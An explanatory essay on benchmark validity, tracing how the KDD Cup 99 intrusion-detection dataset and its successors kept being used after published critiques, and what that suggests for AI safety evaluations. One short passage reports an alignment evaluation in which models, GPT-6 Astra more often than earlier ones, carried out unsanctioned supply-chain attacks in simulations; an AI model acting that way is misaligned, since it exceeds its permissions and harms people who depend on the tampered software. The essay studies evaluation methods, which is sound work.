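# Why discredited datasets keep being used, and what that predicts for AI safety evaluations

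## Benchmarks, safety evaluations and what makes a dataset discredited

Machine-learning researchers judge most new methods by comparing systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Sometimes a critic shows that a benchmark cannot support the conclusions people draw from it, but people keep using it. The best-documented case is KDD Cup 99, a collection of network traffic records for testing attack detectors, which researchers kept using for many years after others had published its flaws. Companies and governments now rely on similar tests to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, so it is useful to understand how flawed benchmarks stay in use and whether flawed safety tests would stay in use in the same way.

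### Datasets, training and testing

A dataset is a collection of examples. In the classic case, each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a picture of a handwritten digit with the digit it shows. Researchers split the examples at random into a training set and a test set. A program adjusts itself on the training set until most of its answers are right. Researchers then run it on the test set, which contains examples not used in training. The split guards against memorisation, because a program that had only stored the training pictures would get those right but fail on new ones.

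To make a benchmark out of this, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, one needs a learning problem, a standard dataset with a fixed split, a metric (the scoring rule) and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, the digit-reading task, where the metric is the share of digits that the program reads correctly. More generally, the score is an average error over the test set:

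error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test items, f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to item i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty (for digits, 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't). Researchers want to know the average error on all the items of that kind the program might ever face. The test-set average estimates this well if the program is independent of the test items, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them, though weaker assumptions are sometimes enough.

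Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have changed this picture a little. They train on an enormous body of text and, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out, don't need special training for a benchmark. Most benchmarks for them are in effect just test sets. Benchmarks are still shared, however. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition that a research community typically chooses the test as a common framework. Using the same test lets researchers compare new results with earlier ones.

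### Detecting intruders on a network

NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. A network intrusion detection system is software that does this with network traffic, usually at a boundary such as where an organisation's network meets the internet. Some systems compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. They detect those attacks well but miss new ones. Anomaly detectors instead model normal traffic and raise an alarm when something departs from it. They can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms, because much harmless traffic is unusual.

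Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network carries a million harmless connections a day and ten attacks, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless connections. Staff will then face 10,010 alarms a day, of which ten are real. The security researcher Axelsson analysed this problem as a case of the base-rate fallacy, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites it as a reason many detectors are unusable in practice.

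In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied a commercial security centre that monitors its clients' networks with a signature-based system. At two client organisations, the system produced about 30 million alerts in 390 days, or some 77,000 a day. Over the same period the centre recorded 42 incidents. Not all the other alerts were false alarms, because the centre counts an incident only when at least one step of an attack succeeds, but people or software still had to sort through them.

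A benchmark for detectors has to represent both ordinary traffic and attacks accurately. If the harmless traffic in the test set is tidier than real traffic, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low, and researchers won't be able to tell from the score.

### How a score can mislead

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks measure abstract constructs, such as "reasoning" or "safety", only indirectly, and that no definite metric exists for them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers and users take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon of interest, the task and the metric, using GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an illustration. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the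 right answer. Validity can fail at any of these three points. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

A test can be invalid because of a shortcut, a feature of the test data that lets a model find the answer without the ability being tested. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could use that to predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Only data from elsewhere would reveal this shortcut, because a random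 split puts scans with the token in both the training and test sets.

Text has shortcuts too. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, survey experiments in which researchers deleted part of each question, so that a human could do little better than guess, and found that models still scored quite well. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict the answers in benchmarks for large language models as well. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums and was in fact watching its questioner.)

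Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks are also published, and Bean and colleagues note that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Most surveys use the term only for training data, but Angulo and colleagues also apply it to answers that a model finds during the test, for example by searching online.

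Saturation is the point at which most systems score near the maximum, so that scores no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure it with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). A gap of three tenths of the standard error gives an index of about 0.91, which they class as very high saturation, while a gap of twice the standard error gives about 0.02. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated. The index measures only how closely the top scores cluster, so it can also be high when all the models do badly, which they call stagnation.

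### Safety evaluations and their readers

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system could or would cause harm. Whether it could and whether it would need different tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, from alignment evaluations, which test how it tends to behave. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) groups both kinds as safety evaluations.

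Zero Energy, the test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is an example of an evaluation for a dangerous capability. The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, then set OpenAI's models to find one and exploit it. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards to test what they could do rather than what they would agree to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

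The AI Security Institute also tested models' conduct, in an alignment evaluation in September 2026. It placed them in simulations and recorded how often they carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model could pass this test and fail the one on the simulated network, or the reverse.

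Developers are usually the first to read evaluation results. Shevlane and colleagues want worrying results to delay or pause a training run, or to change whether and how a company releases a model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that early evaluations could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and that it had therefore scaled up the testing of its safeguards. Governments also read the results. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and Eriksson and colleagues list several provisions of the EU's AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The public mostly sees the scores in news stories and companies' launch announcements, with little detail about the test.

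Those details can change what a result means. The AI Security Institute notes that its simulated networks lack features of well-defended real ones, such as active defenders. A success therefore supports the claim that a model can break into an undefended network of that design, but not, by itself, the claim that it would get past a bank's security team.

### Three conditions

A dataset is discredited when someone has published a flaw in it that invalidates the conclusions users draw from their results, and those users could have known about the flaw.

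A dataset counts as discredited only if the case against it has been published, so private doubts are not enough. If a company finds that its own test is faulty and keeps quiet, outsiders who trust the test are using a bad one, but it has not been discredited.

Whether a dataset is discredited depends mostly on whether it supports the inferences drawn from it. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) reports a general consensus in educational testing that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to machine learning, where a measurement supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions. They borrow the testing theorist Kane's image of an inference as a bridge with several spans, which can fail because of one span even if the rest stand. A dataset is therefore always discredited for a particular purpose,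 and a real, published and embarrassing flaw may leave a user's conclusion intact if that conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption that failed.

Whether users could have known about a critique depends on when it was published and whether they had access to it. A study that appeared five years after a critique in the field's own journals meets this condition, while one that appeared before the critique was merely unlucky. The condition doesn't require that users did know, which an outsider can rarely establish.

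The definition of a discredited dataset is deliberately narrower than that of a bad one. People who rely on a faulty test without knowing about its faults have made an ordinary mistake, which needs no special explanation. Their reliance is puzzling only if a correction was available to read. The definition is also narrower than the grounds for retiring a benchmark, which San Joaquin and colleagues say include saturation, contamination and label errors. A test may deserve retirement just because repeated use has made it less informative, without being discredited.

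### Hard cases

Almost every large dataset has a few wrong labels, and they usually don't discredit it. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, which found errors in 6.49% of the questions. In the worst case, correcting that many questions could shift the gap between two models by about 13 percentage points, because each bad question might have favoured the wrong model and so count twice. A shift that large could reverse a lead of two points but not one of 20. The audit also found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Anyone who has had the chance to read that finding and still cites the virology score as evidence of what a model knows about viruses is using a discredited test, even though the exam as a whole may be serviceable.

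Saturation, when scores reach or come close to the maximum, does not by itself discredit a test. Programs now read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, and that result is still true. Akhtar and colleagues remark that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means the task can count as solved. Similarly, a safety test that every new model passes with full marks still shows that the models have the capability. There are two exceptions. If the scores got that high through a shortcut, the shortcut is the flaw. And once someone has shown that a lead of a tenth of a point is within the noise, the test is discredited as evidence that such a lead is progress, though it can still support other conclusions.

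Whether a contaminated test counts as discredited depends on the model being tested. A test can be worthless for a model that trained on its answers and still be good for one that never saw them. Angulo and colleagues add that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability claimed for it. If the claim is only that a model can recall published facts, it doesn't matter that the model has read them. So a contaminated test counts as discredited for the models that a published finding covers, when users treat the score as proof of ability. Suspicion isn't enough, though outsiders often have nothing more to go on with commercial models because they can't inspect the training data. Filters that search for matching strings of words can also miss contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test questions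 got past such filters, and training on them raised a fairly small model to the level of the much larger GPT-4.

**A dataset withdrawn for privacy reasons** does not count as discredited here. Paullada and colleagues describe the complete removal of Tiny Images, a large picture collection, after an audit of such collections found harmful material that included non-consensual images of women. They also describe protests over face datasets built from personal photographs without the subjects' knowledge. These are good reasons to stop using a dataset, perhaps better ones than a measurement error, but they do not change what a score implies about ability. People who keep using such data are doing a different kind of wrong, with different causes.

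**A test can be valid for one use and not for another.** Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are warier of treating the same scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark central to the development of modern computer vision, is more reliable for comparing models than for predicting their accuracy on new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleaguesrebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original procedure, and ran well-known models on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which of two models classifies images better, but the 2019 results showed that a model's score can't be taken as the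 accuracy to expect on other people's photographs.

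## The KDD Cup 99 intrusion detection data, its flaws and its continued use

KDD Cup 99 is a table of about five million network connections, each labelled as normal or as a particular attack. The connections come from traffic that MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated in 1998 for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Critics published serious objections to the simulated traffic in 2000 and 2003, and to the table in 2007 and 2009. The 2009 critics also released a cleaned-up version, NSL-KDD. In 2015, journals still published at least 46 articles that used KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD.

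### Simulating an air force base

In the 1990s, developers of intrusion detectors had no shared data to test them on. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) describes Lincoln Laboratory's attempt to create some. The laboratory wanted the data to include both attacks and ordinary traffic, because a tester who has only attacks can't count false alarms.

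The data's creators considered recording a working air force network and occasionally attacking it. But nobody in charge of a base would agree to that, the recordings would expose e-mails and passwords, and any real attack that went unnoticed would be labelled as normal. They also considered recording real traffic, removing the private parts and inserting attacks afterwards. They doubted anyone could reliably clean so much traffic, and worried that the inserted attacks would carry artefacts, meaning traces of how the data was made. So they simulated everything on a closed network, partly to avoid artefacts.

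The team first measured which services a local air force base used and how heavily. It then built an isolated network in which a router connected a simulated base, with hundreds of simulated users, to a stand-in for the internet. A modified version of the Linux operating system made a few computers appear to be many. Scripts simulated managers answering mail, secretaries writing memos and programmers compiling code. The simulated attackers included a spy, a novice hacker and a malicious employee, and they mostly used already well-known attacks.

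The laboratory gave developers of detectors seven weeks of traffic with the attacks marked, then two weeks of unmarked traffic, and scored their answers. It ran a second evaluation in 1999, which included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack, according to *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues.

### From packets to a table

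A data-mining group at Columbia University entered the 1998 DARPA evaluation, and its leader described the entry in a data-mining newsletter (Stolfo 1998, *JAM at the DARPA IDS Evaluation*). The group converted the 1998 traffic into a table and gave it to the KDD Cup, the data-mining field's yearly competition. Competitors had to build a program that told "bad" connections from "good" ones.

Network traffic is a stream of packets, small chunks of data that most learning algorithms can't use directly, so each row in the KDD Cup table represents one connection, with 41 features and a label. Some features describe the connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Others count recent connections to the same machine or service, or record events inside the connection, such as failed logins. The training set has 4,898,431 rows and the test set has 311,029. The test set includes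 14 types of attack that aren't in the training set, so that entrants couldn't succeed just by learning the known ones.

The table was much more convenient than the packets. A researcher with a new classification algorithm could load it and get a score without knowing much about networks. *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* (Özgür and Erdem, 2016) gives this convenience as the reason researchers have used the table far more than the raw DARPA data.

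The attacks fall into four classes, which Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), define as follows:

- In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker keeps a machine too busy to serve its legitimate users. An example is "smurf", in which the attacker sends requests to a whole network with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that all the replies flood the victim.
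- In a probe, the attacker scans a network for information that would help in getting round its defences.
- In a remote-to-local (R2L) attack, someone who has no account on a machine gains access to it, for instance by guessing a password.
- In a user-to-root (U2R) attack, someone who already has an ordinary account exploits a weakness to gain root access, which means full control of the machine.

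A flood produces an enormous number of connections, while a break-in may need only one. A table with one row per connection will therefore have far more rows for floods than for break-ins, regardless of which matters more.

### The missing check against real traffic

McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, published the first long critique of the DARPA evaluations, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). He worked mostly from the published record, arguing that it should be enough for outsiders to judge an experiment of this size.

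McHugh's main complaint was about false alarms. Lincoln Laboratory compared detectors by plotting the percentage of attacks they caught against the false alarms they raised. False alarms come only from the background traffic, so the comparison is meaningful only if the simulated background sets off detectors about as often as real traffic does. The laboratory claimed that its traffic resembled that of air force bases, but McHugh found little explanation of how it had measured the resemblance beyond some word statistics for e-mails. He also found no sign that anyone had run a detector on both kinds of traffic and compared the alarms. As far as he could tell, the simulation had none of what network researchers call "crud", the odd or malformed packets that fill real traffic. These packets often come from badly written software, and they look suspicious but are harmless.

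A quick look at the files raised more doubts. On four sample days the traffic averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500. More traffic of the same kind should bring proportionally more false alarms, so the laboratory's daily false alarm figures were probably too low for a real base. The laboratory had also included 114 user-to-root attacks but only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks in practice. Nearly all the attacks other than probes were aimed at a handful of machines, so a developer could have cut false alarms by telling a detector to ignore the other machines, though McHugh accused nobody of doing this.

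McHugh was unsure whether any of this mattered: "Perhaps and perhaps not." Many good experiments use artificial settings, but the experimenter has to show that the setting didn't affect the outcome, and Lincoln Laboratory hadn't done so. This criticism left the claim that the traffic was realistic unsupported but didn't show it was false, so a researcher who wanted to use the data could still hope that it was close enough to real traffic.

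### A detector that reads one byte

That hope became much harder to defend after Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared simulated traffic from the second evaluation, in 1999, with real traffic from a server in their university department.

The simulated traffic was far too regular. In its attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses opened connections, compared with 24,924 on the real server. Every simulated request to open a connection carried the same set of options, while the real requests varied widely. About 0.02% of real packets of the most common type had checksum errors, a sign of damaged data, but the week of simulated traffic that Mahoney and Chan checked had none. The attacks would have been easy for anomaly detectors to find because so little else in the traffic was unusual.

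To show how much this mattered, Mahoney and Chan wrote a trivial detector that "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte, a number from 0 to 255, in each packet that asked to open a connection. It recorded which values occurred during training, then raised an alarm during testing whenever a new value appeared, at most once a minute. Of the different bytes they tried, the third byte of the sender's address worked best, catching 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. This was about as good as the top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation, which had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

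Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and ran the same detector again. It caught none of the 177 attacks. Addresses that had revealed attacks in the simulation were no longer unusual, because real servers receive traffic from new addresses all the time.

The best-known artefact is in a different byte, the time-to-live value, a counter that routers use to discard packets caught in a loop. Normal packets in the simulation almost always had a value of 127 or 254. Packets from at least seven kinds of attack had 126 or 253, values that never occurred in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both had the same source address. The value has nothing to do with whether a packet is harmful, so it is a shortcut like the metal token on the X-rays. A detector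 that used only this byte caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms. After the real traffic was mixed in, it caught 5 with 43 false alarms.

Later accounts often overstate this finding. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, writes that all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253. Mahoney and Chan made a weaker claim, and if Brugger were right, 24 catches out of 177 would be a strange result.

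More serious detectors also did worse on the mixed traffic. LERAD, which Mahoney and Chan had built themselves, caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. They also checked whether each detection made sense given how the attack worked. By their own somewhat subjective criteria, 56% of the detections were legitimate before mixing and 83% after. They suggested keeping the simulated attacks and adding real background traffic, rather than abandoning data that had been expensive to make and would be hard to replace. But privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing real traffic, so each would have to add its own, and their results would no longer be comparable.

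### Do the artefacts reach the KDD Cup table?

Mahoney and Chan's 2003 study is weaker evidence against KDD Cup 99 than Brugger suggests. Brugger treats it as having discredited the DARPA data "and by extension" KDD Cup 99, but the study used traffic from 1999, and the KDD Cup table comes from 1998. The table also has no column for the time-to-live value or the sender's address. Tavallaee and colleagues, who otherwise criticized the table severely, concluded that the artefacts Mahoney and Chan found don't affect it, because none of its 41 features depends on them.

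A detector tested on KDD Cup 99 can't use time-to-live values to inflate its score. But McHugh's objection still applies in full, because the table's normal connections come from the 1998 background traffic, which nobody had validated. Mahoney and Chan didn't examine that traffic, but they showed that the background traffic the same laboratory produced a year later made detectors look much better than they were. After 2003, anyone who used a false-alarm rate on KDD Cup 99 to estimate the rate on a real network was relying on an assumption with no evidence for it and some against it.

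### Missing three classes of attack and scoring 93.9%

The table also has faults of its own, and one of them is visible in a simple count of the test set. Özgür and Erdem give these figures:

| Class | Records in the test set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60,593 | 19.5% |
| Denial of service | 231,455 | 74.4% |
| Probe | 4,166 | 1.3% |
| User to root (U2R) | 245 | 0.1% |
| Remote to local (R2L) | 14,570 | 4.7% |
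| Total | 311,029 | 100% |

Suppose a detector recognises every normal connection and every denial-of-service record, and takes everything else for normal. It misses every probe and every break-in, 18,981 attack records in all. Its accuracy is

(60,593 + 231,455) / 311,029 = 292,048 / 311,029 = 93.9%

The detection rate, the share of attack records that the detector flags, hardly looks worse. The detector flags 231,455 of the 250,436 attack records, or 92.4%. It would look good in a results table, though an intruder could easily get past it undetected. The attacks it does catch are also the ones for which it is least needed. Tavallaee and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Leung and Leckie, who pointed out that the two main floods in the data generate so much traffic that other tools can easily spot them.

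Real improvements barely change such a score. If a researcher modified this detector to catch all 245 user-to-root records, its accuracy would rise by 0.08 percentage points. Averaging the detector's success rates over the five classes, weighting each equally, would give 40%, which describes what it can do much better.

Another flaw is that about four fifths of the records are attacks, which are rare on real networks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the normal connections in the test set raises about 600 false alarms. That seems trivial beside 250,000 attack records, but the same rate would overwhelm the staff of a real network.

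### Duplicates and easy records

Tavallaee and colleagues noticed that papers were reporting anomaly detectors that caught 98% of attacks with 1% false alarms, yet few such products were on the market and practitioners didn't consider the technology mature. They looked for an explanation in the data.

They first removed duplicate records, which shrank the training set by 78% and the test set by 75%. Most of the duplicates were attacks. The training set's attack records fell from 3,925,650 to 262,178, while its normal records fell by only 16%. Duplicates in the training set bias a program towards the records it sees most often, at the expense of rare ones such as break-ins. Duplicates in the test set also distort scores, because a program that gets one common record right is credited for it thousands of times.

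Duplicate records also multiply the penalty for a mistake. The support vector machine, a standard method, scored only 65% on the original test set, far below the others. Tavallaee and colleagues traced this to an error on one of the most frequent records. When they used a test set without duplicates, where that record appeared once, the support vector machine's score rose while every other method's fell. A single repeated connection could therefore reverse a comparison between methods on the original test set.

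They then measured how hard the records were to classify. They trained seven common learning methods, with default settings, three times each on random samples of 50,000 training records, and ran the resulting 21 classifiers on the full training and test sets. All 21 gave the right answer for 98% of the training records and nearly 87% of the test records.

The figure for the training set is more damaging because many researchers drew both their training and their test records from that set and never used the KDD Cup test set. A paper that reports a score of 98% on such a sample may have done no better than a textbook method with default settings would.

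No classifier can separate some of the normal connections in the data from attacks, because their features are identical. *KDD 1999 generation faults* (Al Tobi and Duncan, 2018) cites earlier work by Bouzida that found 8,054 normal connections with exactly the same features as an attack called snmpgetattack.

Al Tobi and Duncan also compared the table with the original DARPA files. Lincoln Laboratory's lists for the training weeks contain 250,133 smurf connections, while the KDD Cup training set has 2,807,886, about eleven times as many. For another attack, "pod", the table has only 264 of the original 10,498 records. The extra smurf records may come from duplication, or from the way the conversion counted each packet of a certain type as a separate connection. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Columbia group removed the times and addresses that would have linked each row to its source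 and never published its conversion scripts. Smurf records make up more than half of the training set, so an unexplained step in the conversion strongly influenced what every classifier learned.

### What NSL-KDD repaired

Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD in 2009 as a replacement. It is a derivative dataset, one built by cleaning, sampling or extending an earlier one. They removed the duplicates and then thinned out the easy records. To thin them, they grouped the remaining records by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly, and from each group they kept a fraction equal to one minus the group's share of the total. Records that all 21 got right made up 83.4% of the deduplicated test set, so they kept about 16.6% of those, or 10,694 out of 64,468. The hardest group made up less than 1%, and they kept nearly all of it.

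The result has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. Scores on it spread over a wider range, so differences between methods are easier to see. It is also small enough to use whole, which was an improvement because researchers had been drawing their own samples from the original, and two papers that both named KDD Cup 99 might have tested on quite different records.

Al Tobi and Duncan dispute part of the repair. They agree that the table contains duplicates but don't accept that matching rows are enough to identify them. Two identical rows may describe separate connections between different machines at different times, and the table no longer contains the details that would distinguish them.

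More importantly, cleaning could not change where the records came from. NSL-KDD still consists of simulated traffic from 1998, and nobody has checked its background traffic against a real network. Break-ins are also still scarce, because NSL-KDD's training records were selected from the original training set, which has only 52 user-to-root records.

Tavallaee and colleagues conceded that NSL-KDD still had some of the problems McHugh described and might not represent real networks well. They defended it because there were hardly any public datasets for network intrusion detection, and researchers could still use this one to compare methods. That claim is weaker than saying a high score predicts success on a real network, but it also needs support. A comparison is useful only if the method that does better on the 1998 simulation also tends to do better elsewhere, and they didn't test their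 seven methods on any other traffic. The concession was also easy to miss, because the paper's abstract says the new dataset has none of the shortcomings it mentions, meaning the duplicates and the easy records, and doesn't mention McHugh's criticisms.

### Brugger's three requests

In September 2007, two years before NSL-KDD appeared, Brugger published a letter in KDnuggets, a newsletter for the data-mining community, asking people to stop using the KDD Cup data altogether. Brugger wrote that the data had already lost favor with network security researchers, several of whom had said privately that they would reject any paper based solely on the DARPA traffic. Data-mining researchers were still using the KDD Cup data widely, in respectable peer-reviewed publications. Brugger thought the DARPA traffic still had some use for measuring how many attacks a detector catches, but considered any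 false-alarm figures from it meaningless.

The letter recommended that researchers stop using KDD Cup 99, that the KDD Cup website and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) website, which hosts the data, post a warning beside it, and that reviewers mark down or reject papers whose results came solely from it.

Researchers kept using the KDD Cup 99 data after its flaws were published. Özgür and Erdem found 149 articles in 65 journals that used it from 2010 to 2015, with yearly counts of 14, 16, 25, 25, 23 and 46. All the articles appeared at least two years after Brugger's letter and six years after Mahoney and Chan's study, so the researchers could have known about the problems. *KDD Cup 99 Data Sets* (Siddique, Akhtar and colleagues, 2019) still called the data's extensive use "a matter of concern".

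The count covers only journals in two citation indexes and leaves out conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Özgür and Erdem estimate that including conferences and other indexes would triple it. The count was flat from 2012 to 2014, then doubled from 23 to 46 in 2015, but it doesn't show what share of intrusion detection articles used KDD Cup 99. If the total number of those articles also doubled in 2015, the share would have stayed the same. Özgür and Erdem cite an earlier review which found that nearly 60% of 55 articles on machine learning for intrusion detection, published between 2000 and 2007, used the data.

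Of the 149 articles, 133 used KDD Cup 99 itself, and some used only NSL-KDD. Twenty-three of the articles weren't about intrusion detection. They used the data as a large table for testing methods, such as ways to select features or handle data streams. For that kind of work, it matters little whether the traffic resembles a real network, although the duplicates and easy records still matter. The case that these 23 articles relied on a discredited dataset is therefore weaker.

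For the other 126 it is strong, and many of them added mistakes of their own. Of all 149 articles, 113 tested on records from the training set, which Tavallaee and colleagues had shown yields scores of about 98% with almost any method. Only 38 used the real test set. Some test samples had as few as 80 records. Only 70 articles reported false alarms, which largely determine whether a detector is usable. Newer intrusion datasets existed by then, but the two most popular, ISCX and Kyoto, appeared in only three articles each. Özgür and Erdem list the KDD data's shortcomings and cite Brugger's letter, then offer a checklist for researchers who want to keep using the data.

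UCI did not post a warning on either of its pages for the dataset. The original page, UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999), describes the data as a standard set containing a wide variety of simulated intrusions, and in May 2026 its last-modified date was still 28 October 1999. The page in UCI's newer repository, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (1999), *KDD Cup 1999 Data*, provides a few lines of code for downloading the data into a program and explains how to cite it, but in April 2026 it did not mention any objections to the data. A catalogue of security datasets from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE does warn that NSL-KDD, like the dataset it is based on, should be used "with reservations, if at all".

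Reviewers' decisions are harder to judge, because a count of published papers leaves out the rejected ones. Some journals may have turned away many submissions that used the data. Security conferences were already doing so when Brugger wrote, but Özgür and Erdem didn't count conference papers. Their list of journals does show that plenty of reviewers accepted such papers. *Expert Systems with Applications*, a journal of applied artificial intelligence, published 22 of the 149 articles, more than any other. *Security and Communication Networks* came second with 12, so at least one journal kept accepting them even in the security field, where Brugger thought the argument was over.

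## Errors in the datasets that replaced KDD Cup 99

Three newer datasets have taken over much of the role of KDD Cup 99 and its cleaned-up version, NSL-KDD. The University of New South Wales released UNSW-NB15 in 2015. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick, which had also published NSL-KDD, followed with CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. All three contain more modern attacks than the 1998 simulation, but they were also made in laboratories, where software imitated ordinary users and researchers launched the attacks. One improvement is that the makers published the raw packets as well as the tables, so outsiders can check how one was converted into the other. Those who checked found errors at every stage, from the attacks to the labels.

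### From packets to labelled flows

As in KDD Cup 99, each row in these tables describes roughly one network connection, here called a flow. A program builds flows by reading the recorded packets in order and grouping those that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. (A port number identifies a service on a machine, and web servers usually use 80 or 443.) When the connection closes or a time limit runs out, the program ends the flow and calculates statistics such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction and their average size. The Canadian institute wrote its own program for this, CICFlowMeter, which produces about 80 statistics per flow.

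The last step in making CIC-IDS2017 was labelling its more than 2.8 million flows, far too many to inspect one by one. Its makers knew which machines the attackers used and when each attack ran, so they labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim in that period as an attack. The labels are correct only if the attack really happened, the program split the traffic into flows at the right places, and the two machines exchanged no other traffic during that period.

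### Correcting CIC-IDS2017

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) showed that CICFlowMeter cut connections in the wrong place. Most connections use a protocol called TCP, in which each side sends a "FIN" packet when it has no more data to send. The connection is over only when both sides have sent one, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftovers made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset and about half of the flows in several attack classes. They could also cause the program to record a later flow in the wrong direction. Because the labels depended on which side had contacted the other, some attacks were labelled as harmless.

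Some of the attacks hadn't worked. In one flooding attack, DoS Hulk, the attacker is supposed to keep the web server's connections open, but the version used in the laboratory sent requests to close them. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines. Most of the flows labelled as web attacks contained no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues repaired the program, rebuilt the flows from the raw packets and relabelled the empty attack flows "attempted".

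They then trained one random forest classifier on the original data and another on the corrected data, counting attempted attacks as harmless. The F1 score in this table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and its maximum is 1.

| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
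| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average, all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average didn't change, because harmless flows and floods dominate it, as they do in KDD Cup 99. A researcher who reported only the average would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

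The corrections raised the scores for the rarer attacks, so the errors hadn't inflated them. The original scores were still misleading, because the classifier had learned from the uncorrected data to recognise botnets by the packets that reset a refused connection. Its botnet score partly measured how well it spotted failed connections. Since 2021, the original CIC-IDS2017 has therefore been discredited as evidence that a detector recognises botnets or web attacks.

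Engelen and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the corrected data was better. This is weak evidence, because scores would also be near 1 if the attacks were too easy to detect. The result for cross-site scripting also comes from a test set of about seven flows.

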